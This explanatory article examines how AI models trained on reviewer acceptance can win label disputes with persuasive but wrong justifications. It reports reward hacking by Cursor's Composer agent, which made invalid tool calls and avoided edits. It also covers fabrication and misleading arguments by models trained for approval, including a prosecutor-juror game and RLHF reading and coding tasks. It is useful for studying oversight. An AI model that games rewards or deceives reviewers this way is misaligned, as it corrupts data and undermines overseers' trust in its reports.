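# How AI models can win label disputes with persuasive but wrong justifications

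## What is a label dispute, and why ask a model to justify itself?

In machine learning, a label is the answer or grade attached to an example, such as the word "cat" for a photograph or the verdict "correct" for a piece of code. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, and they test it by counting how often its outputs match labels it has not seen. Both steps treat the label as correct. A label dispute begins when a model's answer differs from the label and someone has to decide which to keep.

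This decision used to be easy because the labeller usually knew more than the model. Ansh observed in a post on the forum LessWrong that supervised learning relies heavily on that advantage and works less well as models overtake the people who label for them. A weak label comes from a person or model less capable at the task than the model in training, though any single weak label may still be correct.

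A model may know better than the labels it learns from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a large language model has already learned a lot before it sees any labels for a task. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some grasp of whether a program does what the user asked. The labels then only need to draw out that knowledge.

Labels can also be wrong because of mistakes in how they were produced. To label MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical score calculation, GPT-3.5 matched patient notes to questions, GPT-4 extracted the clinical facts, and scripts computed the scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found extraction errors, arithmetic errors, and questions that the notes could not answer. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin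 for albumin and recorded a value no living patient could have.

### How often the label is at fault

Experts get labels wrong as well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, collected from specialists who had already solved them. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have failed several. Astra had not objected, but the organisers chose to look again, and the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. In every one of those cases, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. The agent's final score was 49 out of 50.

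Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, did this kind of checking on a larger scale. Physicists audited 308 apparent model errors from six benchmarks. Most were questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The physicists attributed 19 of the errors to the model, 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, and 95 to a grader that had rejected a right answer. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. The 95 are the clearest cases of right answers marked wrong, since a faulty question does not by itself make the model's answer right.

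Automatic flags have a more mixed record than those audits, which began with strong models and expert checkers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag examples where a trained model gave another class a much higher probability than the given label. They showed each example to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three endorsed it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this test, from 15 of 100 for handwritten digits to 275 of 307 for sound clips. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten well-known test sets, and about 6% for the image collection ImageNet.

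The flags were less accurate in cybersecurity. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) flagged questions on which most of their models disagreed with the label, then used an automated verifier to look up 998 of them. The verifier confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%) and dismissed 653 flags as false alarms. By contrast, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of the items its statistical indicator flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag.

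Part of this spread is arithmetic. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have wrong labels. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly, whether or not the label is right, will disagree with 40 of the wrong labels and 190 of the right ones, so only 17% of its disagreements expose an error. At 98% accuracy, the counts are 49 and 19, and the share rises to 72%. Results from image recognition are consistent with this. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that between 42% and 48% of the errors counted against the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled. Better models should therefore be right in a larger share of their disputes, but they will still be wrong in some, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

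A label can be wrong only if the question has a right answer, and some disputed questions have none. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn from the scores. The reward model's scores contradicted 26% of the human preferences in a dataset that was part of its training data, often on ambiguous entries.

### Overriding the label without telling anyone

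One response to weak labels is to let the model overrule them during training. Burns and colleagues studied this through weak-to-strong training: they fine-tuned a small model on true answers, had it label fresh examples, and trained a much larger model on those weak labels. To keep the larger model from copying the small one's mistakes, they added an auxiliary confidence loss, a loss being the quantity that training drives down. Let p be the strong model's probability that the answer is yes, w the probability in the weak label, and p̂ the strong model's own answer forced to a flat 1 or 0, with a cut-off that puts half of each batch on either side. The loss, as the paper's earlier version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), sets it out, is then

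$$L = (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{CE}(p, w) + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{CE}(p, \hat{p})$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for the mismatch between a prediction and its target, and α is the weight on the model's own answer. Together the two terms pull p towards a blend of the label and that answer. Suppose the label gives yes a 20% probability and the model answers yes. With α at 0.75, the maximum for the largest models, the blend is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pushes the model towards yes even though the label favoured no.

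This can work very well. Burns and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between a weak labeller and a strong model trained on true answers, then checked how much of that gap the strong model closed when trained on the weak labeller's labels instead. With their smallest labeller and largest strong model, the confidence loss raised the median share closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The confidence loss helped little, or made results worse, when the two models were close in size.

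Later results are weaker. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight gain, using a lower weight on the model's own answer. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried the loss on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with GPT-2 as the labeller. The strong model reached 62.2% accuracy, below the 64.9% of the labeller it was meant to surpass. Their own method replaces labels more openly. A classifier estimates whether the strong model knows the answer, and if the estimate is high enough, the model's answer replaces the weak label. This method reached 68.6% on BoolQ.

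Both methods override the label silently. If the model is confidently wrong, training reinforces the mistake and nobody learns that there was a disagreement. With flagging, the model instead reports that it thinks the label is wrong, and a reviewer, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides. Ansh divides the ways to cope with weak supervision into strengthening the overseer and getting the student to generalise past its labels. Flagging combines elements of both, because it uses what the student knows but leaves the decision to the overseer.

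### The flagging loop

Suppose a program should return the second-largest value in a list of numbers, and a weak labeller grades it "correct" after running a few tests. Such grades are sometimes wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken.

The stronger model receives the task, the program and the grade, and flags the grade as wrong. It then writes a justification for the reviewer to read, arguing that the program returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3, though the second-largest value is 3. If the reviewer accepts the flag, the grade changes to "incorrect". If the reviewer rejects it, the grade stands. The model may also receive the decision as a reward.

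A flag without a justification shows the reviewer only that the model disagrees with the label. At the hit rate Berriche and colleagues found, a reviewer working from flags alone would redo several questions from scratch for each error caught. Ye and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where it is easier to add computing time than physicians' hours. With a justification, the reviewer knows where to look. The reviewer may also be able to check a claim they could not have come up with themselves, which matters most when they are less capable than the model.

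The model may still be wrong. Suppose the task description says that repeated values count separately. Then 5 is the right output for 5, 5, 3, and the original grade was correct. The justification describes the program's output accurately but is wrong about what the output should be. A reviewer who runs the program and sees the 5 but doesn't reread the description will accept the flag.

| | Reviewer accepts the flag | Reviewer rejects the flag |
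|---|---|---|
| **Model right, label wrong** | The error is gone from the data | The wrong label stands |
| **Model wrong, label correct** | Wrongful win: a wrong label replaces a correct one | The correct label stands |

A wrongful win is an accepted flag against a correct label. A model can win a dispute this way without deceit, by sincerely misreading the task. The table covers every case for a two-way grade, such as correct or incorrect. When there are many possible answers, there is a fifth case, in which both the label and the model's replacement are wrong.

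A reviewer's true acceptance rate, *t*, is the share of correct flags they accept, and their false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong flags they accept. The difference, *t* − *f*, is a simple measure of discrimination, meaning how well the reviewer tells correct flags from wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts every flag has a *t* and an *f* of 100%, so their discrimination is zero.

The audit by Ye and colleagues is close to a real-world version of this loop, but without the reward. A model reviewed 1,047 patient notes, each with its question, its existing label and a record of how the label was produced. The audit flagged as likely errors the 279 items (26.6%) whose labels the model rejected in at least four of five runs. A physician on the team then picked seven flagged items in his own specialty, read the model's critiques and agreed with all seven. His agreement is encouraging,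 but he gave it just after reading the model's arguments. None of the seven flags was known to be wrong, so the result gives no estimate of *f*.

A second check provides stronger evidence. A separate run of the model recomputed the scores without seeing the existing labels. Physicians then worked through 50 of the items where the two sets of labels differed most, without seeing either set. Their answers matched the recomputed label on 37 items and the original on 10. This sample does not represent the whole benchmark, but it shows that the model was usually more reliable than the original label where the two differed sharply.

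Wrong labels also harm training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B. The only difference was whether the reward used the original or the recomputed labels. Late in training, the copy with recomputed labels averaged 51.9% on the physicians' 50 items, and the other averaged 38.4%. Whenever a model wins a dispute it should have lost, a wrong label goes back into the data.

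### Informing and persuading

A justification can get more flags accepted by informing the reviewer or by merely persuading them. An informative justification raises the acceptance rate for right flags (*t*) more than the rate for wrong flags (*f*), so *t* − *f* grows. A merely persuasive one raises both rates by about the same amount, or raises *f* more. In an invented example, a reviewer gets 100 flags, half of them right.

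| Justification | *t* | *f* | *t* − *f* | Errors fixed | Wrongful wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 25 | 10 |
| Informative | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 40 | 10 |
| Merely persuasive | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 40 | 25 |

Persuasive justifications raise total acceptances from 35 to 65, but the net gain in correct labels (errors fixed minus wrongful wins) stays at 15. A dashboard that counts acceptances would still show this as progress. Informative justifications raise the net gain to 30, with only 50 acceptances.

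The mix of right and wrong flags matters as much as the reviewer. If R flags are right and W are wrong, the net gain is R*t* − W*f*. With the same invented rates and the 238 real errors and 653 false alarms from the cybersecurity audit, the informative justifications produce a net gain of about 60 correct labels, while the merely persuasive ones produce a net loss of about 136. The reviewer would have done less harm with no justifications than with the merely persuasive ones.

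A reviewer can't tell from the wording of a justification which kind it is. "Returns 5 on the list 5, 5, 3" is specific and easy to test, and it helps if the reviewer also checks the task description. "The handling of repeated values is unsound" could accompany a right flag or a wrong one, and gives the reviewer nothing to run. Flags based on a concrete computation have a good record in at least one field. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a numerical check on mathematical statements translated into a formal language. In one dataset, it flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and expert review found real defects in all 41. In another, 8 of 12 flagged statements had real defects, and the four false alarms came from mistakes in adapting the checker to that project's data. These figures measure how often the flags were right, not how much reading the computation would change a reviewer's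 *t* and *f*. Measuring that change requires some flags whose correctness is known independently of the reviewer's verdict.

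## Why does rewarding accepted flags favour persuasion?

The reviewer's verdict is an obvious basis for rewarding a model trained to flag labels, because every flag gets a verdict, while the label's correctness is in dispute. Suppose the model gains *a* points for an accepted flag, loses *b* points for a rejected one, and gets nothing if it doesn't flag.

### The flagging threshold

Let *q* be the model's estimate of the probability that it is right and the label is wrong. The reviewer accepts right flags at the rate *t* and wrong flags at the rate *f*, so the chance of acceptance is

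$$P(\text{accept}) = qt + (1-q)f$$

The model's expected reward for flagging is *a* times this chance, minus *b* times the chance of rejection. That beats silence when

$$P(\text{accept}) > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If the penalty for a rejected flag equals the reward for an accepted one, flagging increases the model's expected reward whenever acceptance is more likely than not. If the penalty is three times the reward, the chance of acceptance has to exceed 75%.

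Under this rule, whether a flag is right affects its reward only through the reviewer's decision. A flag that is certain to be right receives (*a* + *b*)(*t* − *f*) more, on average, than one that is certain to be wrong. This difference shrinks as the reviewer gets worse at telling right flags from wrong ones, and it is zero if the reviewer can't tell them apart at all.

In this formula, raising *t* by one percentage point raises the chance of acceptance by *q* points, while raising *f* by one point raises it by 1 − *q* points. When *q* is 0.3, raising *f* increases the chance of acceptance more than twice as much as raising *t* by the same amount. So when a flag is probably wrong, the model gains more from making errors convincing than from making correct claims clearer.

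### An example with 1,000 disagreements

In an invented example, a model disagrees with 1,000 yes-or-no labels. It has a 60% chance of being right on each of 600 labels and a 30% chance on each of the other 400. The model's estimates are accurate, and *a* and *b* are both 1, so flagging a label increases its expected reward when the chance of acceptance is above 50%.

With plain justifications, the reviewer accepts 80% of right flags and 30% of wrong ones. The chance of acceptance is 60% for the stronger group and 45% for the weaker one, so the model flags only the 600 in the stronger group. If more persuasive justifications lead the reviewer to accept 85% of right flags and 60% of wrong ones, the chances rise to 75% and 67.5%, and the model flags both groups.

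| | Plain justifications | Persuasive justifications |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags sent** | 600 | 1,000 |
| **Flags accepted** | 360 | 720 |
| **Acceptance rate** | 60% | 72% |
| **Accepted flags that were right** | 288 (80%) | 408 (57%) |
| **Wrongful wins** | 72 | 312 |
| **Net gain in correct labels** | 216 | 96 |
| **Model's total reward** | 120 | 440 |

The acceptance rate goes up and the model's reward more than triples, while the benefit to the data falls by more than half. Part of that fall comes from the original 600 flags. The reviewer now accepts 450 of them, and 306 of those (68%) are right. The rest comes from the 400 weaker flags, which the model previously had reason not to raise. They add 140 points to its reward and leave the data with 66 fewer correct labels than if it had not raised them.

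With plain justifications, the model gains by flagging a label only if *q* is above 40%. With persuasive ones, it gains at any value of *q*, even when it is certain the label is correct, because *f* alone is above the 50% threshold.

Leaving a wrong label unflagged also does harm, but the reward doesn't include that harm. In the plain case, the model doesn't flag 400 of its disagreements, and 120 of these involve a wrong label that reviewers never learn about.

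### Why no intent to deceive is needed

The threshold describes a model that works out its chances, but a model can end up behaving the same way without calculating anything. Training on acceptance reinforces whatever the model did before an acceptance, regardless of why the reviewer agreed.

Suppose half of a model's justifications for wrong flags are plain and half are polished. The reviewer accepts 30% of the plain ones and 60% of the polished ones. The developers keep the accepted justifications and train the model to write more like them. Two-thirds of those are polished, so about two-thirds of the next batch will be too. After three rounds, the polished share is 89%, and *f*, the share of wrong flags the reviewer accepts, has risen from 45% to 57%. These numbers are invented, but the process needs only some variation in style and a reviewer who responds to it, so it can happen without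 any deliberate deception by the model.

Picking the best of several drafts can have the same effect without any training. In another invented example, one draft in ten would convince the reviewer of a wrong flag, and four in ten would convince them of a right one. If the model sends a single draft, *f* is 10% and *t* is 40%. If it instead writes 16 independent drafts, and a scoring program picks a convincing one whenever there is one, *f* rises to 81% and *t* to over 99%. Discrimination falls from 30 points to under 19, even though the reviewer is no more gullible than before.

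Each draft might be an honest attempt, with the bias coming from which drafts are selected. Checking a model for signs of dishonesty could therefore miss the problem.

### When the incentive is harmless

Rewarding acceptance works well if *f* stays low. In the example of 1,000 disagreements, suppose the reviewer accepts 80% of right flags but only 10% of wrong ones. The model flags the stronger 600, the reviewer accepts 312, and 288 of those (92%) are right. With *f* near zero, the model can raise its reward only by being right more often or by explaining its correct flags better, and both improve the data.

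The incentive can also be harmless when an honest argument is the easiest way to win. If a program fails on some input, the model only has to name that input for the reviewer to run. To win with a false claim about the same program, the model would have to fake a failure that survives the same test. Honest arguments lose this advantage when the claim is vague or hard to check.

Even if *f* is low before training, it can rise afterwards, because training on acceptance rewards anything that makes acceptance more likely. The reviewer has to stay reliable against the arguments the model produces after many rounds of selection, which may be quite different from its early ones.

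### Economic models of interested advisers

Economists have studied the same problem with lobbyists, salespeople and lawyers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of their theories into those where advisers can withhold information but cannot lie, and those where advisers can say whatever they like without penalty.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic account of communication in which messages carry no direct penalty for the sender. A better-informed sender signals to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

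In a simple example, the truth is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. The receiver can't trust an exact report, because the sender would inflate it, but can trust a report of "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The receiver then guesses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the sender wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the truth is lower, the sender prefers the low guess, and if it is higher, the high one, so the sender never gains by lying.

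Crawford and Sobel also showed that signals become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. A model rewarded only for acceptance is at the opposite extreme, since it gains from acceptance whether or not its flag is right. If a certain wording won more acceptances, the model would earn more reward by using it for right and wrong flags alike. A fully rational reviewer would realise this and ignore the wording, but some reviewers are swayed by a confident tone, and training on acceptance exploits this.

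Justifications often contain facts that the reviewer can check, which brings them closer to the theories where lying is impossible. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when a decision maker can depend on such facts from people with a stake in the outcome. A single interested party may be enough if the decision maker is sceptical, knows which facts matter and knows what the party wants. The decision maker can then treat a missing fact as a bad sign, so the party has little to gain by hiding it.

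In the second-largest-value example, the justification could report the program's output accurately but leave out the line in the task description about repeated values. A reviewer who knew that repeats were the key issue would be suspicious of the omission and ask about it, but one who knows less than the model may not realise there is anything to ask about. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties does not generally protect an uninformed or unsophisticated decision maker, although it can if the parties' interests are opposed enough.

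Reporting all the evidence honestly doesn't remove the problem either. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome truthfully.

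If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Anyone it points to then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

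The evidence does not help the judge reach more just verdicts. Acquitting everyone would have produced 70, and the investigation also produces 70, with 30 guilty people convicted and 40 innocent people acquitted. In the terms used for flags, *t* is 100% and *f* is about 43%, so discrimination is 57 points, better than the 50 points with plain justifications in the earlier example. Half of the convictions are still wrong because so few defendants were guilty.

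A model that chooses which tests to run on a disputed program is like the prosecutor, but with fewer restrictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't conceal a result once it is known, whereas a model could run twenty tests and report only one unless someone logs its work.

Paying advisers based on the decision reached also has an economic rationale. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) starts from the fact that an employer can observe a decision more easily than the quality of the information behind it. If a single investigator looks for evidence for and against a change and finds both, the two cancel out and nothing changes, just as if the investigator had found nothing. Pay that depends on the decision therefore gives one person little reason to search both sides thoroughly. Two advocates on opposite sides, each paid for winning, both have a reason to search.

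By this argument, rewarding accepted flags encourages a model to search hard for wrong labels but does little to make it look for reasons a label might be right. In the basic flagging loop, nobody defends the label against the model's objections.

### A coding assistant trained on acceptances

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Tab model with almost exactly the reward described above. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) give a simple version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. The threshold *b*/(*a* + *b*) is then 25%, so the model gains by making a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is higher than that. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's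 size and whether the model can jump to other places in the code.

Cursor released each new version to users, collected their responses for up to two hours, and adjusted the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of acceptances hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement would then have come from dropping suggestions that users were going to reject, as the threshold is meant to do.

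Rewarding acceptance is fairly safe in code completion. Programmers usually know what they were about to type, so they can judge well whether a suggestion matches it, and the suggestion comes with no argument in its favour. But an accepted line earns the same reward whether or not it contains a subtle bug. Jackson and colleagues report how often users accepted suggestions, but not how often the accepted code was correct. GitHub's *The road to better completions* goes a little further for its own assistant, Copilot. Alongside a 12% higher acceptance rate, it reports 20% more characters that users both accepted and kept, which means the code survived at least some later scrutiny.

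Cursor had more trouble with Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. One case involved tool calls, which Composer must format correctly to read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw out training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a penalty on a task it was likely to fail by making one. Composer started doing this, and Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

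Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. When a reward penalises mistakes but not inaction, a model can drift towards doing too little. In a label dispute, that would mean leaving wrong labels unreported, which is the opposite of over-flagging.

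The reward penalised honest failures but not broken tool calls. The Cursor team describes the broken calls as deliberate, but this difference in penalties is enough to explain them without that assumption.

### Bug reports to curl

In 2019 the maintainers of curl, a free program with billions of installations that transfers data over the internet, began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities. By the time the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the scheme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of more than $1,100 each. The false reports came from people, some of whom used AI, so any reward went to the person and not to a model. But these people had the same incentive as a model rewarded for accepted flags.

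Language models made it very easy to write a convincing report. If the effort of sending a false report was worth a dollar (an invented figure), then at that average payment it was worth sending even with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Stenberg (2026) examines one such report in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. In a confident tone, it blamed a crash that never happened on a function that did not exist, and it included an invented record of a debugging session and invented contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash.

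*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI-made junk and that only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Even at the low end, that is about 30 hours of work for every genuine vulnerability. Because the team rejected nearly everything, the bounty did harm mainly by wasting reviewers' time, not by rewarding false reports. A reward based on acceptance doesn't account for that time unless someone designs it to.

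Stenberg tried to increase the penalty for false reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. These measures didn't make *b* large enough, and the bounty ended on 31 January 2026. A notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith.

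The quality of reports then improved greatly. In March, curl started taking reports through the HackerOne platform again, still without paying for them (*curl security moves again*, 2026). In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that false reports were no longer a problem. The volume of reports was about double that of 2025, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, around its level before the flood of AI reports.

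The timing is weak evidence that ending the bounty improved the reports, because the AI tools were improving too. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied that curl had changed nothing and that the tooling had changed. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he added that reports now often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be hard to produce and now takes a prompt or two. That fits the idea that people send honest reports when they are easy to produce. Nobody tested the two explanations separately, for example by keeping the bounty while the tools improved.

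Accurate reports can also overwhelm reviewers. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, calling the break a "summer of bliss". The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has welcomed corrections to his books for over fifty years, stopped looking at any sent after 25 November. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) explains that readers with language models were sending reports faster than he could read them, and that the vast majority of recent reports duplicated earlier ones.

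Exaggerated reports also continued after the bounty ended. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source software. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, while three were not bugs. curl had recently raised its bar for minor vulnerabilities, which accounts for some of the gap between claimed and confirmed vulnerabilities. It paid nothing for these reports, so a bounty can't explain the overclaiming.

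The remaining report described curl's safe code as the flaw and proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. If the maintainers had accepted the report, it would have been like a model winning a label dispute with a wrong justification.

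## Do models trained for approval become more convincing without becoming more correct?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on accepted challenges to labels. A direct test would measure *t* and *f* before and after such training.

Some work comes close to addressing this question. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic is rewarded only for convincing a judge of the correct verdict, so the trainer must already know the answer. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes a model trained to persuade academic reviewers who have already criticised a paper, which is much like disputing a label. Its designers left out criticisms that called for new experiments, partly to keep the model from inventing data.

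### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

The closest match is a courtroom game that doesn't reward correctness. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) bases the game on criminal trials heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model plays the prosecutor and makes three arguments from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model plays a juror and gives its probability of convicting after each argument. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one.

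When the juror's probability started at 10%, training increased its average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor model and from 37 to 86 for another. The juror therefore finished at 96% on average. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, an average that high means the juror finished below 50% in fewer than one game in ten. Unless nearly all the test cases were strong, the juror was no longer telling strong cases from weak ones.

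The prosecutor's fabrications, meaning claims with no basis in the evidence list, rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutor fabricated something in 73% of games after training against a juror who started at 50%, and in nearly all games after training against a more sceptical juror who started at 10%. A reviewer who is merely harder to convince may therefore get more invented evidence.

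Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games in which the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest arguments. After adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between prosecutor models and prompts, they found that honest appeals to logic were associated with higher final probabilities. So were fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror, which were among the tactics with the strongest associations.

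The prosecutor models did not always recognise their own fabrications. When asked whether claims they had invented were true, versions from later in training made more mistakes than earlier ones, and they did worse when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of the fabrication was therefore error rather than deliberate deception.

The prosecutor in this game has to argue for conviction in every case, whereas a flagging model in a label dispute can stay silent. The experiment also doesn't compare the juror's verdicts with the truth, so it gives no value for *t* or *f*. The fabrication counts are weaker evidence because they come from the same model that played the juror. But this also means that the model could identify unsupported claims when asked to look for them, even though arguments containing such claims had persuaded it as a juror.

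El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so they don't show how common deception was before the training.

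### Human reviewers with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence involving people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to predict people's judgements, then training a language model to get high scores from it. Wen and colleagues asked whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at looking right.

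The model had two tasks. In the reading task, it chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

The reading task used two versions of the reward, one from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming task rewarded passing the two easiest tests of each program, to imitate human reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This reward's correlation with the reviewers' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different reviewers' verdicts (0.63).

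Human reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question. They could see the passage, but it was too long to read in that time, at around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

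Accuracy hardly changed, but the reviewers approved more of the outputs and made more mistakes.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False acceptance rate (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, verdicts on arguments** | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Reading, general preferences** | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programming, two easy tests** | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

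If half the answers are right, the reviewers' discrimination, *t* − *f*, equals 100% minus twice their error rate. About half the answers were right with the general-preference reward, so by this formula discrimination fell from about 18 points to about 4. With the other reading reward, the reviewers' error rate rose above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

In the programming task, reviewers put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds against 540 for the untrained model's and writing slightly more tests. Training had made the programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of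 the full set. In the reading task, both models invented evidence, but reviewers found the trained model's inventions more convincing.

A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and *f* rose much less. However, the explanations in the reading task were generally unconvincing and often left reviewers unsure, because the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers.

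They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its programs. The detector did little better than chance on the model trained for approval.

### What the re-examination leaves standing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on these experiments and found serious problems in the code. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models never saw the passage, so the reward could not measure whether an answer was correct.

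They first reproduced the original pattern for the general-preference reward, which rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the reward rose with it, and they found no reward hacking.

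The missing text may not be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened passages and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The new model or the new prompts must have made some difference, and the team did not have the computing budget to test them separately.

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long document either. They added that cutting off text is common in popular training software, and that they had neither prompted the models to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded them for it. They conceded that where unintended deception begins is debatable. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these features, although it presents its training as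 standard practice. The judges in the earlier work that the team cited as a precedent had aids such as a tool for verifying quotations.

The disagreement is about how widely the result applies. Real people did make more mistakes after the training, and nobody has repeated that part of the study. But in the reading task, the finding now covers only cases where the model lacks the information to be right and the reward can't detect that it is wrong. Some label disputes are like this, such as when the question is too hard for both the model and the reviewer. When the model can find the answer and the reviewer can see the evidence, the corrected experiment suggests that training for approval may mostly improve accuracy.

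The corrected experiment had no human reviewers, so it did not measure *f*. The share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, but the remaining wrong answers may have become more convincing, less convincing or neither.

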